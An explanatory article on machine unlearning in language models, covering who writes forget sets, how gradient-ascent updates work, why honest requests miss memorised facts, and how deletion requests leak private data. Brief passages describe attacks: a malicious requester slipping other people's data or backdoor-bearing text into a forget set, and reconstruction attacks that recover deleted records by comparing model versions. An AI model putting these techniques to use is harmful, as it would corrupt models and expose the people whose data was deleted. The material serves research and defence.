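# Who should define what a model forgets: the security and auditability risks of user-supplied forget sets

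## What a forget set is and how a request changes a model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data, or at least to stop the model reproducing them. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have personal data erased. A company can comply by deleting a row from a database, but it can't do the same with a language model, because training spreads the effect of each document across billions of numerical weights. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) points out that those weights carry no direct link back to the documents. Since then, copyright and licensing disputes have led authors, newspapers and musicians to want material removed too.

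Most unlearning methods work from a forget set, a list of examples to remove. In research this list usually comes with the benchmark, but elsewhere somebody has to write it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Anchors to Supervision* that most existing methods for language models rest on the strong and often unstated assumption that the person who asks for removal will supply the list.

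### One request from start to finish

Suppose a private individual finds that a chatbot gives his old address and describes a lawsuit whenever someone types his name, and he asks the company behind it to stop this. He is the requester, and the company, which controls the model and would carry out the unlearning, is the provider.

He starts by identifying the target, perhaps with just a name and a one-line description. Li and colleagues call this an anchor and give the example of "Taylor Swift" with a note that she is an American singer-songwriter. An anchor identifies the person but not the specific text to unlearn, so in the usual research set-up he must also supply the forget set, which consists of passages, or questions with their answers, that mention the address and the lawsuit.

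The provider then briefly trains the model further on those examples with the usual goal reversed, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. This also tends to weaken the model's other knowledge, so the provider usually mixes in a retain set, made up of examples whose effect on the model should be kept. According to Li and colleagues, the retain set is typically general text such as Wikipedia, and some pipelines add a neighbour set of similar but unrelated material. For this requester, the neighbour set might contain facts about other people in the same town.

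Finally, the provider tests the updated model by asking about the address and the lawsuit, then about other things to see what else has changed. Unlearning often works only partly. Li and colleagues ran such a test on RWKU, a benchmark whose targets are real famous people, using the forget set it supplies. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.68 on questions about the targets. After gradient ascent, the reversed training just described, it scored 0.60, and with a retain set added it scored 0.53. The score on neighbouring facts, which ideally would not change, fell from 0.69 to roughly 0.64 in both cases.

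Even a score near zero would not prove that a model had forgotten. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten, but the results differed when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. Researchers also disagree on how many things to measure. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) lists three customary axes of evaluation, including how thoroughly the forget set is removed, but scores eleven methods at three model sizes on four axes.

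### Exact and approximate unlearning

Complete success is usually defined by comparison with a model that was never trained on the data. If $D$ is the training set and $F$ is the forget set, then $R = D \setminus F$ is the rest of the training set. In the formal theory, the retain set is all of $R$, but in a working pipeline it is a small sample of $R$ or a stand-in such as Wikipedia.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Write $P(\Theta)$ for the probability distribution over the models that a procedure might produce. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the term "machine unlearning", follow earlier work in defining exact unlearning as

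$$P(\Theta') = P(\Theta_R),$$

where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ is a model that the provider trains from scratch on $R$ alone. The simplest way to meet this condition is to do that retraining. It is seldom practical. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, give two reasons: the provider must keep a complete copy of the training data, and training a large modern network from scratch costs too much to repeat for each request.

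Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality to a bound,

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(P(\Theta'),\, P(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathrm{Dist}$ is some measure of the gap between two distributions and $\tau$ is the gap one is willing to tolerate. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output can reveal about any one record. It requires that for every set $S$ of possible models

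$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are close to zero, an observer who inspects the model can hardly tell whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. It also matters what one compares. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, a survey of the field, speak of strong unlearning when the internal weights are close and weak unlearning when only the final outputs are. A model that passes the weak test may still hold the data in its weights.

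For large language models, "approximate" unlearning often means something weaker than any of these definitions. Gradient ascent and similar updates are meant to move the model toward the retrained model, usually with no proof of how close it gets.

### The update

Let $L_F(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on the forget set when its weights are $\theta$. For a language model the loss on a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text, so a high loss means that the model finds the text surprising. Gradient ascent repeats the step

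$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla_\theta L_F$ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. The only difference from ordinary training is that this update adds the gradient term instead of subtracting it.

Most methods fit a more general objective,

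$$\min_\theta \;\; \ell_F(\theta) + \lambda\, L_R(\theta),$$

in which $\ell_F$ is a forget loss, a quantity that shrinks as the model gets worse at the forget set. The term $L_R$ is the loss on the retain set, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the provider cares about preserving the rest. Setting $\ell_F = -L_F$ and $\lambda = 0$ gives back plain gradient ascent. Huang and colleagues study that case and two variants. One adds the retain loss at full weight ($\lambda = 1$). The other replaces it with a penalty for any drift between the new model's output probabilities and the old model's on retain examples.

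A retain term is needed because ascent steps push harder as unlearning proceeds. Suppose the model gives a word in the forget set probability $p$. If we look only at the raw score behind that probability, an ascent step lowers the score by $\eta(1-p)$. For a memorised word with $p = 0.99$, the score falls by $0.01\eta$. Once unlearning has brought $p$ down to $0.05$, a step lowers the score by $0.95\eta$. The steps keep lowering the score even after the word has been forgotten, so a provider who runs too many will damage the model.

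Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats each forget example as a rejected answer and lowers its probability relative to a frozen copy of the original model. The updates shrink as that probability falls, so the model tends to deteriorate more slowly than under gradient ascent.

### The assumption that the examples were in the training data

All the definitions above assume that $F \subseteq D$, meaning that every example in the forget set was in the training set. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers generally overlook this condition. The update formula does not require it, since the formula contains only the weights, the step size and the forget set, not $D$. A language model assigns a probability to any string, including a made-up sentence, so the loss and gradient can be computed and the update applied even for text that was never in the training set.

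By the same arithmetic, text from outside the corpus can push harder than text from inside it. A memorised word has $p$ near 1 and hardly moves the score at first. An unfamiliar word has a small $p$ and moves it a great deal. (How far the weights move depends on other factors too, so this is a tendency and not a rule.)

Retraining, by contrast, ignores requested data that was never in the training set. If the forget set shares nothing with the training set, then $D \setminus F = D$, so the provider retrains on the same data as before and, apart from random variation, gets the old model back. The mistaken request wastes money but doesn't harm the model. Suppose the man in the example includes an article that was never in the corpus, about a namesake's lawsuit. Retraining would ignore the article, while gradient ascent would train the model against it. Approximate methods avoid the cost of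 retraining but lose its built-in check that the requested data was in the training set. Huang and colleagues show that a hostile requester can exploit the missing check to ruin an image classifier.

Providers can find it hard to look up the examples themselves. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI told Canadian privacy regulators investigating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that linking training data to a particular requester can be extremely complex because the datasets are unstructured. If the person has a common name and no other detail, such as an email address, confirms that the data is about them, OpenAI tells the requester only whether the name appears in the training data.

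### Removing influence and stopping an output

The opening definition of unlearning has two goals, removing the influence of data and stopping the model from reproducing that data. Yoon and colleagues argue that "unlearning" should refer only to the first. They would call the second suppression, editing, refusal or alignment, depending on the technique.

One of their cases shows how far the goals can diverge. A developer trains its model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and its model gets better at mathematics. The owner of the solutions later demands their removal. The developer could teach its model to refuse every problem in the disputed dataset, and a test made of those problems would show perfect forgetting. But the model would still be better at new problems than it would have been without the data. By the retraining standard, it would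 have unlearned nothing that matters, because a model trained without the solutions would not have the extra skill.

Removing the influence of a forget set can also leave the information in the model. If the man's forget set contains three web pages about his lawsuit and the corpus holds a fourth, a model retrained without the three may well still output the story. The retraining has completely removed the influence of those three pages, but it fails the man because he wanted the story gone.

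On this view, gradient ascent and NPO are suppression methods, because they lower the probability of selected outputs without guaranteeing a match with the retrained model. Other techniques scramble the model's internal representation of a topic, overwrite a fact with a substitute, or train the model to say "I don't know". Filters on the prompt or the answer do not change the weights. Yoon and colleagues cite several earlier results in which supposedly forgotten content came back after a paraphrase, a change of language, a little further training, or quantisation (a routine compression of the weights).

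They also answer the objection that nobody can retrain a frontier model just to have a comparison. In that case, they say, a developer should name the best available substitute, such as a checkpoint from before the disputed data went in, or claim only non-disclosure. That seems fair as a rule for making claims. It probably won't change common usage, and they accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if people qualify it with explicit guarantees. They also grant that non-disclosure is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs. It may be all that the man with the lawsuit wants, but it wouldn't satisfy a novelist who objects that an unlicensed book helped to train the model.

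Removing the influence of training documents requires a list of those documents, which normally only the provider can identify. Stopping an output requires a description of what must not appear, and the requester is often the best judge of that. A forget set written by a requester is usually such a description, but the formal definitions treat it as a list of training documents.

### Records, works and whole entities

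How hard it is to write the list also depends on what the person wants removed. Xu and colleagues catalogue requests to remove single samples, whole classes, features (one attribute across many records) and all the data from one client in a system that trains on many people's devices. For language models, a rougher division into records, works and entities is more useful.

A record is a bounded item, such as one patient's file or one email, and the mathematics fits this case best. If the provider kept its training data organized, someone can find the record and $F$ is well defined.

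A work, such as a novel or a song, is also bounded, but reviews quote it, fans post the lyrics, and other sites host copies. The rights holder owns the text but does not know where else it appears in the corpus.

An entity is a person, organisation or subject that the model has learned about from many sources, and a request to forget one has no clear boundary. Yoon and colleagues ask whether "forget Stephen King" would cover the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Requests to forget single facts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital? Someone has to decide, because inspecting the training data won't settle the question. Li and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which many methods, when given an entity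 request, removed little beyond the listed examples, and the results depended heavily on the quality of the list.

### Who could write the list

Most research assumes that the data subject, the person whom the data describe, chooses what goes in the forget set. Data subjects know which facts hurt them but cannot see the whole corpus. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of participants in a medical study who do not know one another and cannot communicate, so each decides based only on their own data and what they can learn from the model.

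A rights holder, such as an author or a publisher, knows the work and may act for many people at once. In another example from the same paper, members of a guild worry that their work is in the training data and let the guild decide whether to ask for deletion. The provider could also compile the list, either by searching the corpus or by questioning the model about an anchor. It has the best access but also an interest in keeping the job small. An outside body, such as a court, a regulator or an auditor, could draw up or approve the list. It has less at stake but depends on the provider for access to the data.

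Li and colleagues see risks of disclosure, manipulation and poor auditability when the requester writes the list. To have his address forgotten, the man must first send it to the provider, together with the lawsuit and perhaps private papers that were never in the corpus. Anyone who intercepts or mishandles the file learns what he wanted hidden. The list is also used in a training run, so a malicious requester can alter the model, for instance by including other people's data or text that carries a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger. The provider must judge whether the sender has the right to ask and whether the scope is correct, but has little to check either against.

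### What providers do now

*What Should LLMs Forget?* reports that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its search results, 84% of them from private individuals. There seems to be no comparable public count of how often providers have changed a deployed model's weights on request. Documents published by providers and regulators mostly suggest that providers control the model's outputs instead.

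OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes an actual request procedure. The requester submits the personal details at issue, links to chats in which they appeared, detailed reasons and proof of identity, and OpenAI weighs each case against interests such as freedom of expression. If OpenAI agrees, it says it will keep the information out of ChatGPT's responses, but not whether it will do so with a filter or by changing the model. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* similarly offers to remove verifiable personal data "from model outputs". The request form collects something closer to an anchor with sample outputs than to a forget set.

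In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it declined to comment on whether an erasure request was involved. The incident shows that OpenAI had a filter that could block a name, but not that it uses the filter for erasure.

*Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarises responses to a 2024 consultation. Developers and industry bodies mainly argued that retraining a model to erase someone's data was impractical or not technically feasible, and that erasure should happen in the application, particularly through output filters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Event Report FPF July 2025 Roundtable* (2025) defines unlearning broadly enough to include changes to any part of a system,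 including input and output filters. A company that announces "unlearning" in this sense may have left its model's weights unchanged.

Regulators are not satisfied with how AI developers handle personal data. The Canadian investigation found that OpenAI had failed to give people adequate means to access, correct and delete their data. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October 2026 ten large developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, including by giving people stronger ways to exercise their rights. It also reports that the ICO still thinks current training practices make it hard to comply with the law. According to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), the regulator considers removing a person's details from a trained model one of the problems that remain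 open. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that AI firms say they can remove music from a trained model, and questions whether they can.

If a provider relies on filters, a bad request can block the wrong name but cannot corrupt the model's weights. Requests could still expose the requester's own information, since OpenAI's form already asks for identity documents and links to the offending chats.

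## Why honest requests miss what the model has memorised

Even if the man with the lawsuit is honest and careful, he can't write an accurate forget set, because he can't search the training corpus for pages about him or inspect the weights to see what the model kept from them. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note that the facts behind a request may come from unknown records, and that a convenient forget set can omit some of the records that contributed.

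Even with access to the pretraining data, isolating the data about one entity would be extremely hard, according to *Opt-Out* (2024). The paper's dataset draws on Wikipedia instead and has 15,651 forget examples for 20 entities, nearly 800 each. A private individual is unlikely to write that many and probably has no Wikipedia page to copy from.

People can question a chatbot about themselves, but its answers are a poor guide to what it has memorised. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, point out that personal information may surface in some contexts and not in others. They built a tool to help people check for it, and found that GPT-4o could produce 11 of 50 personal features with at least 60% accuracy for ordinary EU residents. Some of these, such as gender and languages spoken, are often easy to guess from a name, so a correct answer doesn't prove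 that the model memorised anything. A wrong answer or a refusal doesn't prove that a fact is absent from the weights, since an output filter may be hiding it.

Phrasing also strongly affects whether a memorised fact shows up. *What Should LLMs Forget?* tests for memorised facts about 200 real people, half of whom have little presence on the web, using eleven phrasings of each fact. When the model had to prefer the true answer in every phrasing, Llama 3.1-8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. When one successful phrasing was enough, the figure for the well-known people rose above 80%. A requester who tries one or two questions could easily conclude that the model hasn't memorised a fact that it would reveal to someone who phrased the question differently.

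### A list of ten facts

Suppose a man asks a provider to make its model forget ten facts about him. The model has memorised six facts about him, but only four are on his list. Even if the provider unlearns everything on the list perfectly, the other two memorised facts remain in the model. The model never memorised the remaining six facts on his list, so there is nothing to remove, but the provider trains against them anyway.

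His list therefore covers two thirds of what the model memorised, and only 40% of the list is useful. He can't easily fix one fault without making the other worse. If he adds more facts, he may include the two leaks he missed, but he will probably also add more facts that the model never memorised. If he cuts the list down to what he has seen in the chatbot's output, he leaves out any memorised facts that haven't appeared there yet.

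The model may also have memorised false statements that the requester would never think to list. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as memorised if the model reproduces it consistently, even if it is false, because the model will still output it to users.

### The experiment with fictitious authors

Kim and colleagues call the gap between the list and the model's knowledge "forget-set misalignment". To study it, they needed to control what the model knew, so they used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. No model could have learned about these fictitious people before training on TOFU.

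They picked 20 authors as targets and sorted 15 of each author's pairs into three groups of five:

- leaked and requested: the model learned them, and the request includes them;
- leaked but omitted: the model learned them, but the request leaves them out;
- requested but never learned: the request includes them, but the model never saw them.

They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, on the two leaked groups and on every pair for the other 180 authors, which served as the retained material. Finally, they ran gradient ascent without a retain term, once for each of two requests. The first request contained only the leaked and requested pairs, and the second added the never-learned ones. The second request has both of the faults in the man's list, because it includes facts the model never learned and omits some that it did learn.

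The table gives the average probability that the model assigned to the correct answers, before unlearning and after 60 steps.

| Question-answer pairs | Before | After the incomplete request | After adding never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Leaked but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retained (other authors) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The incomplete request worked on the facts it listed. The model also became less likely to produce the omitted facts, but only by about as much as it did for facts about unrelated authors. The model was getting worse at everything, and it made almost no difference that the omitted facts were about the same person as the requested ones.

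Adding the never-learned facts barely improved forgetting of the requested ones (from 0.312 to 0.292) but cut the retained figure from 0.658 to 0.412. Retained facts also fared worse under the larger request at similar levels of forgetting, so a stronger overall push on the model does not fully explain the difference. The retained figure was 0.749 when the incomplete request had reduced the requested facts to 0.442, but only 0.485 when the larger request had reduced them to 0.410.

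The damage looks milder in the text the model wrote. Kim and colleagues also measured how much of each reference answer appeared in the model's answer. On the retained facts, this score fell from 0.991 to 0.640 after the incomplete request and to 0.609 after the larger one. So most of the loss came from running gradient ascent at all. The never-learned facts added little to it, though they did much more harm to the model's confidence in the right answers.

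### How an update on one set changes another

The explanation needs one formula. Write $g_F$ for the gradient of the loss on the forget set $F$, and $g_D$ for the gradient of the loss on any other set $D$. For one small step of gradient ascent, with step size $\eta$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss on $D$:

$$\Delta L_D \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The sum is large and positive when moving the same weights in the same direction raises both losses, so unlearning $F$ also damages the model's knowledge of $D$. If the sum is near zero, the step leaves that knowledge roughly unchanged.

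For the incomplete request, call the requested facts $A$, the omitted facts $O$ and the retained facts $R$. Some of the loss on $O$ comes from general damage to the model, so Kim and colleagues subtract the change on $R$:

$$\Delta L_O - \Delta L_R \approx \eta\,\big(\langle g_A, g_O\rangle - \langle g_A, g_R\rangle\big).$$

If forgetting spread from some facts about an author to the rest, this difference would be clearly positive. Instead, it stayed near zero throughout the run, while the same difference for the requested facts rose sharply. The update therefore affected the author's omitted facts about as much as it affected facts about other people.

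For the over-broad request, let $N$ be the never-learned facts. The loss on $F$ is an average over all its examples, so the change on the retained facts splits into two parts:

$$\Delta L_R \approx \eta\,\frac{|A|}{|F|}\,\langle g_A, g_R\rangle + \eta\,\frac{|N|}{|F|}\,\langle g_N, g_R\rangle.$$

The first part is the harm that normally comes with erasing something the model knows. The second part is harm with no benefit, because the model never knew those facts. The two groups were the same size in the experiment, so each had a weight of one half. In the man's list, the never-known facts have a weight of 6/10.

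Kim and colleagues found that $\langle g_N, g_R\rangle$ was far larger than $\langle g_A, g_R\rangle$ throughout the run. They reason that the gradient for a memorised fact is mostly specific to that fact. The model has stored nothing specific to a never-learned fact, so the gradient for that fact overlaps broadly with what the model uses to answer other questions. Gradient size probably contributes too, because gradient ascent makes larger updates on text to which the model assigns low probability.

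The formula holds for one small step, so it can predict which sets the model will do worse on and in what order, but not how well it will perform after 60 steps. Kim and colleagues recomputed the gradients at every step and measured the final performance directly.

### Other methods and real people

Plain gradient ascent with no retain term is the crudest method in use, and a provider would probably choose a gentler one. Kim and colleagues ran a larger test on TOFU with four methods: gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a retain loss, NPO, and training the model to decline to answer. They compared the complete list of facts the model had learned with two automatically written lists, which covered less than a fifth of those facts under a strict matching test.

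With all four methods, the poor lists left the target answers more likely than the complete list did. Under NPO, for instance, the probability of the target answers was 0.318 with the complete list and 0.562 and 0.634 with the poor ones. Incomplete lists therefore seem to be a problem whatever the method. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) supports this. It tested five methods, and most removed knowledge of an entity more effectively when the forget set covered more of what the model knew about it. Larger sets covered more, with diminishing returns, but did more harm to the model's general ability.

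The evidence on over-broad lists is more mixed. When Kim and colleagues applied their gradient analysis to three automatically written lists, the loss on retained facts rose by 3.53 for the list in which 91% of the facts were ones the model had not been taught, by 0.31 for the list with 68%, and by 0.11 for the list with 54%. The loss rose more as the share of untaught facts increased, as expected, but three lists that also differ in other ways can't establish a trend. In the four-method test, the two poor lists did more damage to retained facts than the complete list only with the method that included a retain loss (0.759 and 0.768, against 0.843). With the other three methods, the complete list did more damage, perhaps because it also produced more forgetting.

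Requesters at least don't need to get the wording exactly right. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid random words in the forget set or had a model rewrite it. In one test, they used RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the target material, to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Accuracy on questions about that material fell from 0.639 to 0.323 with clean text, 0.338 with about 30% of the text hidden, and 0.314 with rewritten text. Another unlearning method, NPO, was similarly robust on the Harry Potter books. Results got noticeably worse once more than about 30% of the text was hidden.

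This doesn't contradict the finding about omitted facts, because Wang and colleagues removed words from within each example rather than whole facts, and most of the important terms survived. But the RMU result shows that forgetting can spread from a set of articles to questions about the same subject, so the near-zero spread between facts about a fictitious author may not hold for every method and target.

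Kim and colleagues trained their model directly on each fact about the fictitious authors, until it gave nearly every correct answer a probability close to 1, and withheld other facts entirely. A model learns facts about a real person from many pages, and it learns some of them only well enough to answer certain phrasings of a question, so these facts don't divide cleanly into learned and never learned.

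Kim and colleagues got a weaker result when they tested real public figures using RWKU, a benchmark of famous people. They compared its standard forget sets with sets matched more closely to the model's knowledge. Gradient ascent cut the score on questions about the targets from 0.521 to 0.065 with the standard sets and to 0.060 with the matched ones, so better matching hardly helped. (Li and colleagues saw a much smaller drop with gradient ascent on the same benchmark, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the set-up.) But both kinds of set came from questioning the model, so neither resembles a list that a person writes from memory. None of these experiments asked real people to write their own lists. The mechanism is well supported, but we cannot infer from the TOFU figures how many leaks a typical request would leave.

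### Similar passages left in the training data

A request can also name the right fact but miss other passages that express it. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a provider unlearns one example but leaves near-copies of it in the training data.

The researchers began with small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. For each target image, they made five similar ones by blanking out parts of it. They then retrained the model from scratch without the target and applied a technique that reconstructs training images from a model's weights. The technique still produced a close likeness of the target if the similar images had been in the data, but could not recover it if they had never been there.

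For language models, they took 50 question-answer pairs from a safety dataset, generated 50 paraphrases of each, and mixed these with 2,450 other examples. They fine-tuned several small models on the result and applied eight unlearning methods to single targets. After unlearning, the models generally answered the paraphrased questions less well than just before it, but better than before fine-tuning. With one method, the model lost its basic ability to answer. The targets were usually harder to forget when the training data had included their paraphrases, although a few results for one model did not fit this pattern.

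Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that even retraining falls short of the original definition of unlearning, which requires removing a sample's whole influence. By the retraining standard this is wrong, because what remains comes from the other images, just as the man's story could survive through a web page he didn't list. But the result matters to a requester under either definition, because to remove the story by retraining, the provider would have to find its whole corpus footprint, meaning every passage that may help the model reproduce it.

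The test is harsher than most real cases. Paraphrases made up half of the language dataset, and few private facts appear on the web in 50 different wordings, though details of a widely reported lawsuit might.

The same study offers a partial remedy. For images, the researchers removed the five similar examples along with the target and retrained the model. The reconstruction then no longer resembled the target. On one dataset, this lowered accuracy by only 0.5% compared with removing the target alone. For language models, they generated new paraphrases of the target, added noise to the model's internal representations, and unlearned everything together. Scores on the similar questions then fell almost to their level before fine-tuning.

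A provider could do the same with a fact the man listed, without asking him for every wording. It could not do this for the two facts he left out, because it would have nothing to paraphrase.

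## What a request reveals about the material to be forgotten

Even an accurate forget set compromises privacy. The man with the lawsuit must show the provider what he wants hidden. The provider's answer can reveal whether a document was in the training data, and anyone who compares the model before and after the update may be able to work out what the provider removed.

### The upload and the copy the provider keeps

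The man's list creates a new copy of sensitive text. Web pages about him may be wrong or out of date, but his own list confirms which facts are true and which ones he minds people knowing. In the earlier example, he listed ten facts, of which the model had memorised only four. To remove those four, he disclosed all ten, including six that the model could not have revealed. Listing more facts might catch more leaks, but it would also disclose more about him.

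Some requesters can avoid the upload. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) mentions methods that need only a record's index. That could work for a hospital patient with a file number, but the man doesn't know which pages are in the corpus or how the provider numbers them. Li and colleagues would replace his list with a short anchor.

The provider also has to keep the data until it has finished unlearning. Gradient ascent and most related methods compute gradients on the forget set, so a provider that deleted the examples as soon as the request arrived could not carry it out. As Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out, each run is expensive, so organisations often save up requests and process them in batches, and the data may wait for months. They divide the risk to a person at time $t$ into two parts:

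$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \mathcal{R}_D(t) + \mathcal{R}_M(t).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_D$ is the risk from the stored data, such as a breach or a hospital employee who looks up a patient out of curiosity, and $\mathcal{R}_M$ is the extra risk from a model trained on that data. Both add up over time. A request ought to end both, but under the usual procedure they continue until the provider has updated the model. If the man uploads private papers that were never in the corpus, the storage risk for those papers begins with his request. Newatia and colleagues say the GDPR permits temporary retention for unlearning, so a provider may prolong the exposure without breaking the law.

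### What a yes or no gives away

A provider needs a way to reject requests to forget data it never used, since training against such data can damage the model. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) includes membership checks among the possible defences. The provider looks up each submitted example in the training set and rejects any it can't find. But a requester who learns the result also learns whether the example was in the training set, which an attacker would otherwise have to guess.

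The mere fact that a person's record was in a training set can be sensitive. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, give the example of a model trained on clinical records and associated with a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set may learn that the patient has the disease. Suppose an employer poses as an employee and asks the provider to remove that employee's record. If the provider replies that it found the record and will remove it, the employer learns that the employee has the disease.

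Membership inference normally only estimates from the model's behaviour whether material was in the training set, whereas looking it up there gives an answer that is close to certain. Nobody seems to have measured how much information real decisions leak, so the seriousness of the problem is unclear. Some providers do give this kind of answer. The Canadian investigation heard that OpenAI may tell a requester with a common name whether that name appears in its training data. This reveals little when the name is common, but the same answer about a whole document would reveal much more.

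The provider can reduce the leak by verifying a requester's identity before searching for the record, so that an impostor gets the same refusal whether or not the record is there. It could also send everyone the same neutral reply, but then honest requesters couldn't tell whether it had done anything, and a provider could use the neutral reply to avoid telling a novelist whether it trained on their novel.

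A neutral reply to a deletion request may not hide whether the provider acted on it. Chen and colleagues note that if the model's output for a record doesn't change between two queries, the attacker can conclude that no unlearning has happened. The attacker can use this test when the provider screens requests or retrains from scratch. If the provider uses gradient ascent without checking membership, the model changes even if the record was never in the training data, so the attacker can't infer membership from a change.

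### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose an employer publishes the average salary of five employees, which is 50,000. One of them then has their salary deleted, and the average of the remaining four is 45,000. The total fell from $5 \times 50{,}000 = 250{,}000$ to $4 \times 45{,}000 = 180{,}000$, so the deleted salary was 70,000. Neither average reveals this alone, so the deletion exposed a salary that the original average had hidden.

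The example also shows why batching and noise might help. If two people leave at once and the remaining three average 40,000, the total has fallen by 130,000, and an observer learns only what the two earned together. If the employer rounds each average to the nearest thousand, the first total could be off by 2,500 and the second by 2,000, so the deleted salary could be anywhere from 65,500 to 74,500. With a thousand employees, the same rounding could produce an error of almost a million, which would hide the salary.

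A trained model is also a summary of its data, though a much more complicated one. An attacker can similarly compare the outputs of two versions that differ by one record or, with fuller access, their weights.

### From averages to weights

The inference is most direct for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding the results. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who has the weights of such a model before and after a deletion, plus a public sample of similar data, but has never seen the training set.

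Let $X$ hold the features of all the training records and $Y$ their target values, and let the deleted record have features $x$ and target $y$. The old weights $\beta^+$ and the new weights $\beta^-$ satisfy

$$C\beta^+ = X^\top Y, \qquad (C - xx^\top)\,\beta^- = X^\top Y - yx,$$

where $C = X^\top X + \lambda I$ describes how the features vary together, and $\lambda$ is a setting that keeps the weights small. Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

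$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = (y - x^\top\beta^-)\,x.$$

The bracketed term on the right is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record, so the change in the weights multiplied by $C$ is a scaled copy of the record. In the simplest case, the salaries, the only feature is a constant 1 and $C = 5$. The left side is then $5 \times 5{,}000 = 25{,}000$, the amount by which the deleted salary exceeds the new average of 45,000.

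The attacker doesn't know $C$ but can estimate it from the public sample. Regression models usually include a constant feature that equals 1 in every record, so the attacker can remove the unknown scale by dividing the result by its entry for that feature.

Bertran and colleagues tested this on census income data from three US states. They deleted one record at a time, retrained the model fully and reconstructed the deleted record almost perfectly. The models explained only 28% to 35% of the variation in income, and ordinary membership inference against a single version of the model did little better than random guessing. So the leak did not come from memorisation in a large model or from imperfect unlearning.

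Other models have no such exact formula, but a standard approximation gives

$$nH(\beta^+ - \beta^-) \approx -\nabla \ell(\beta^+; x, y),$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $H$ describes how the loss curves around the old weights, which the attacker again estimates from public data. The right side is, apart from its sign, the gradient of the loss on the deleted record. In effect, a provider that releases both versions also releases that gradient. Bertran and colleagues used this to rebuild recognisable images from simple image classifiers. The results were less even here, and for one type of classifier their attack did only about as well as picking the public record whose prediction had changed most.

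### Confirming that a record was deleted

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still learn something about deleted data from its outputs. Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who holds a candidate record and wants to know whether the provider deleted it. The attacker submits the record to the versions of the model from before and after the deletion and compares the probabilities they assign to each possible answer. To learn what a deletion looks like, the attacker first trains imitation models on other data, then retrains them with some records removed.

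Chen and colleagues measured the attack by AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack scored 0.882 against a decision tree trained on income data, compared with 0.497 for membership inference on the original model alone. The figures for one large image classifier were 0.881 and 0.630. But the attack scored only 0.511 against a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Even when an attacker has both versions of the model, success depends heavily on the model and the data.

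Batching deletions helped somewhat. When Chen and colleagues deleted 0.2% of the training records at once, the attack's AUC against a logistic regression model fell from 0.972 to 0.842, because the other deletions partly masked each record's effect. That is still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and larger batches make people wait longer for their data to be deleted.

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to each training update, worked better in this test. Training both versions of the logistic regression model with it lowered the AUC from about 0.97 to about 0.5. However, the provider has to use it before anyone asks for a deletion, and it makes the model less accurate.

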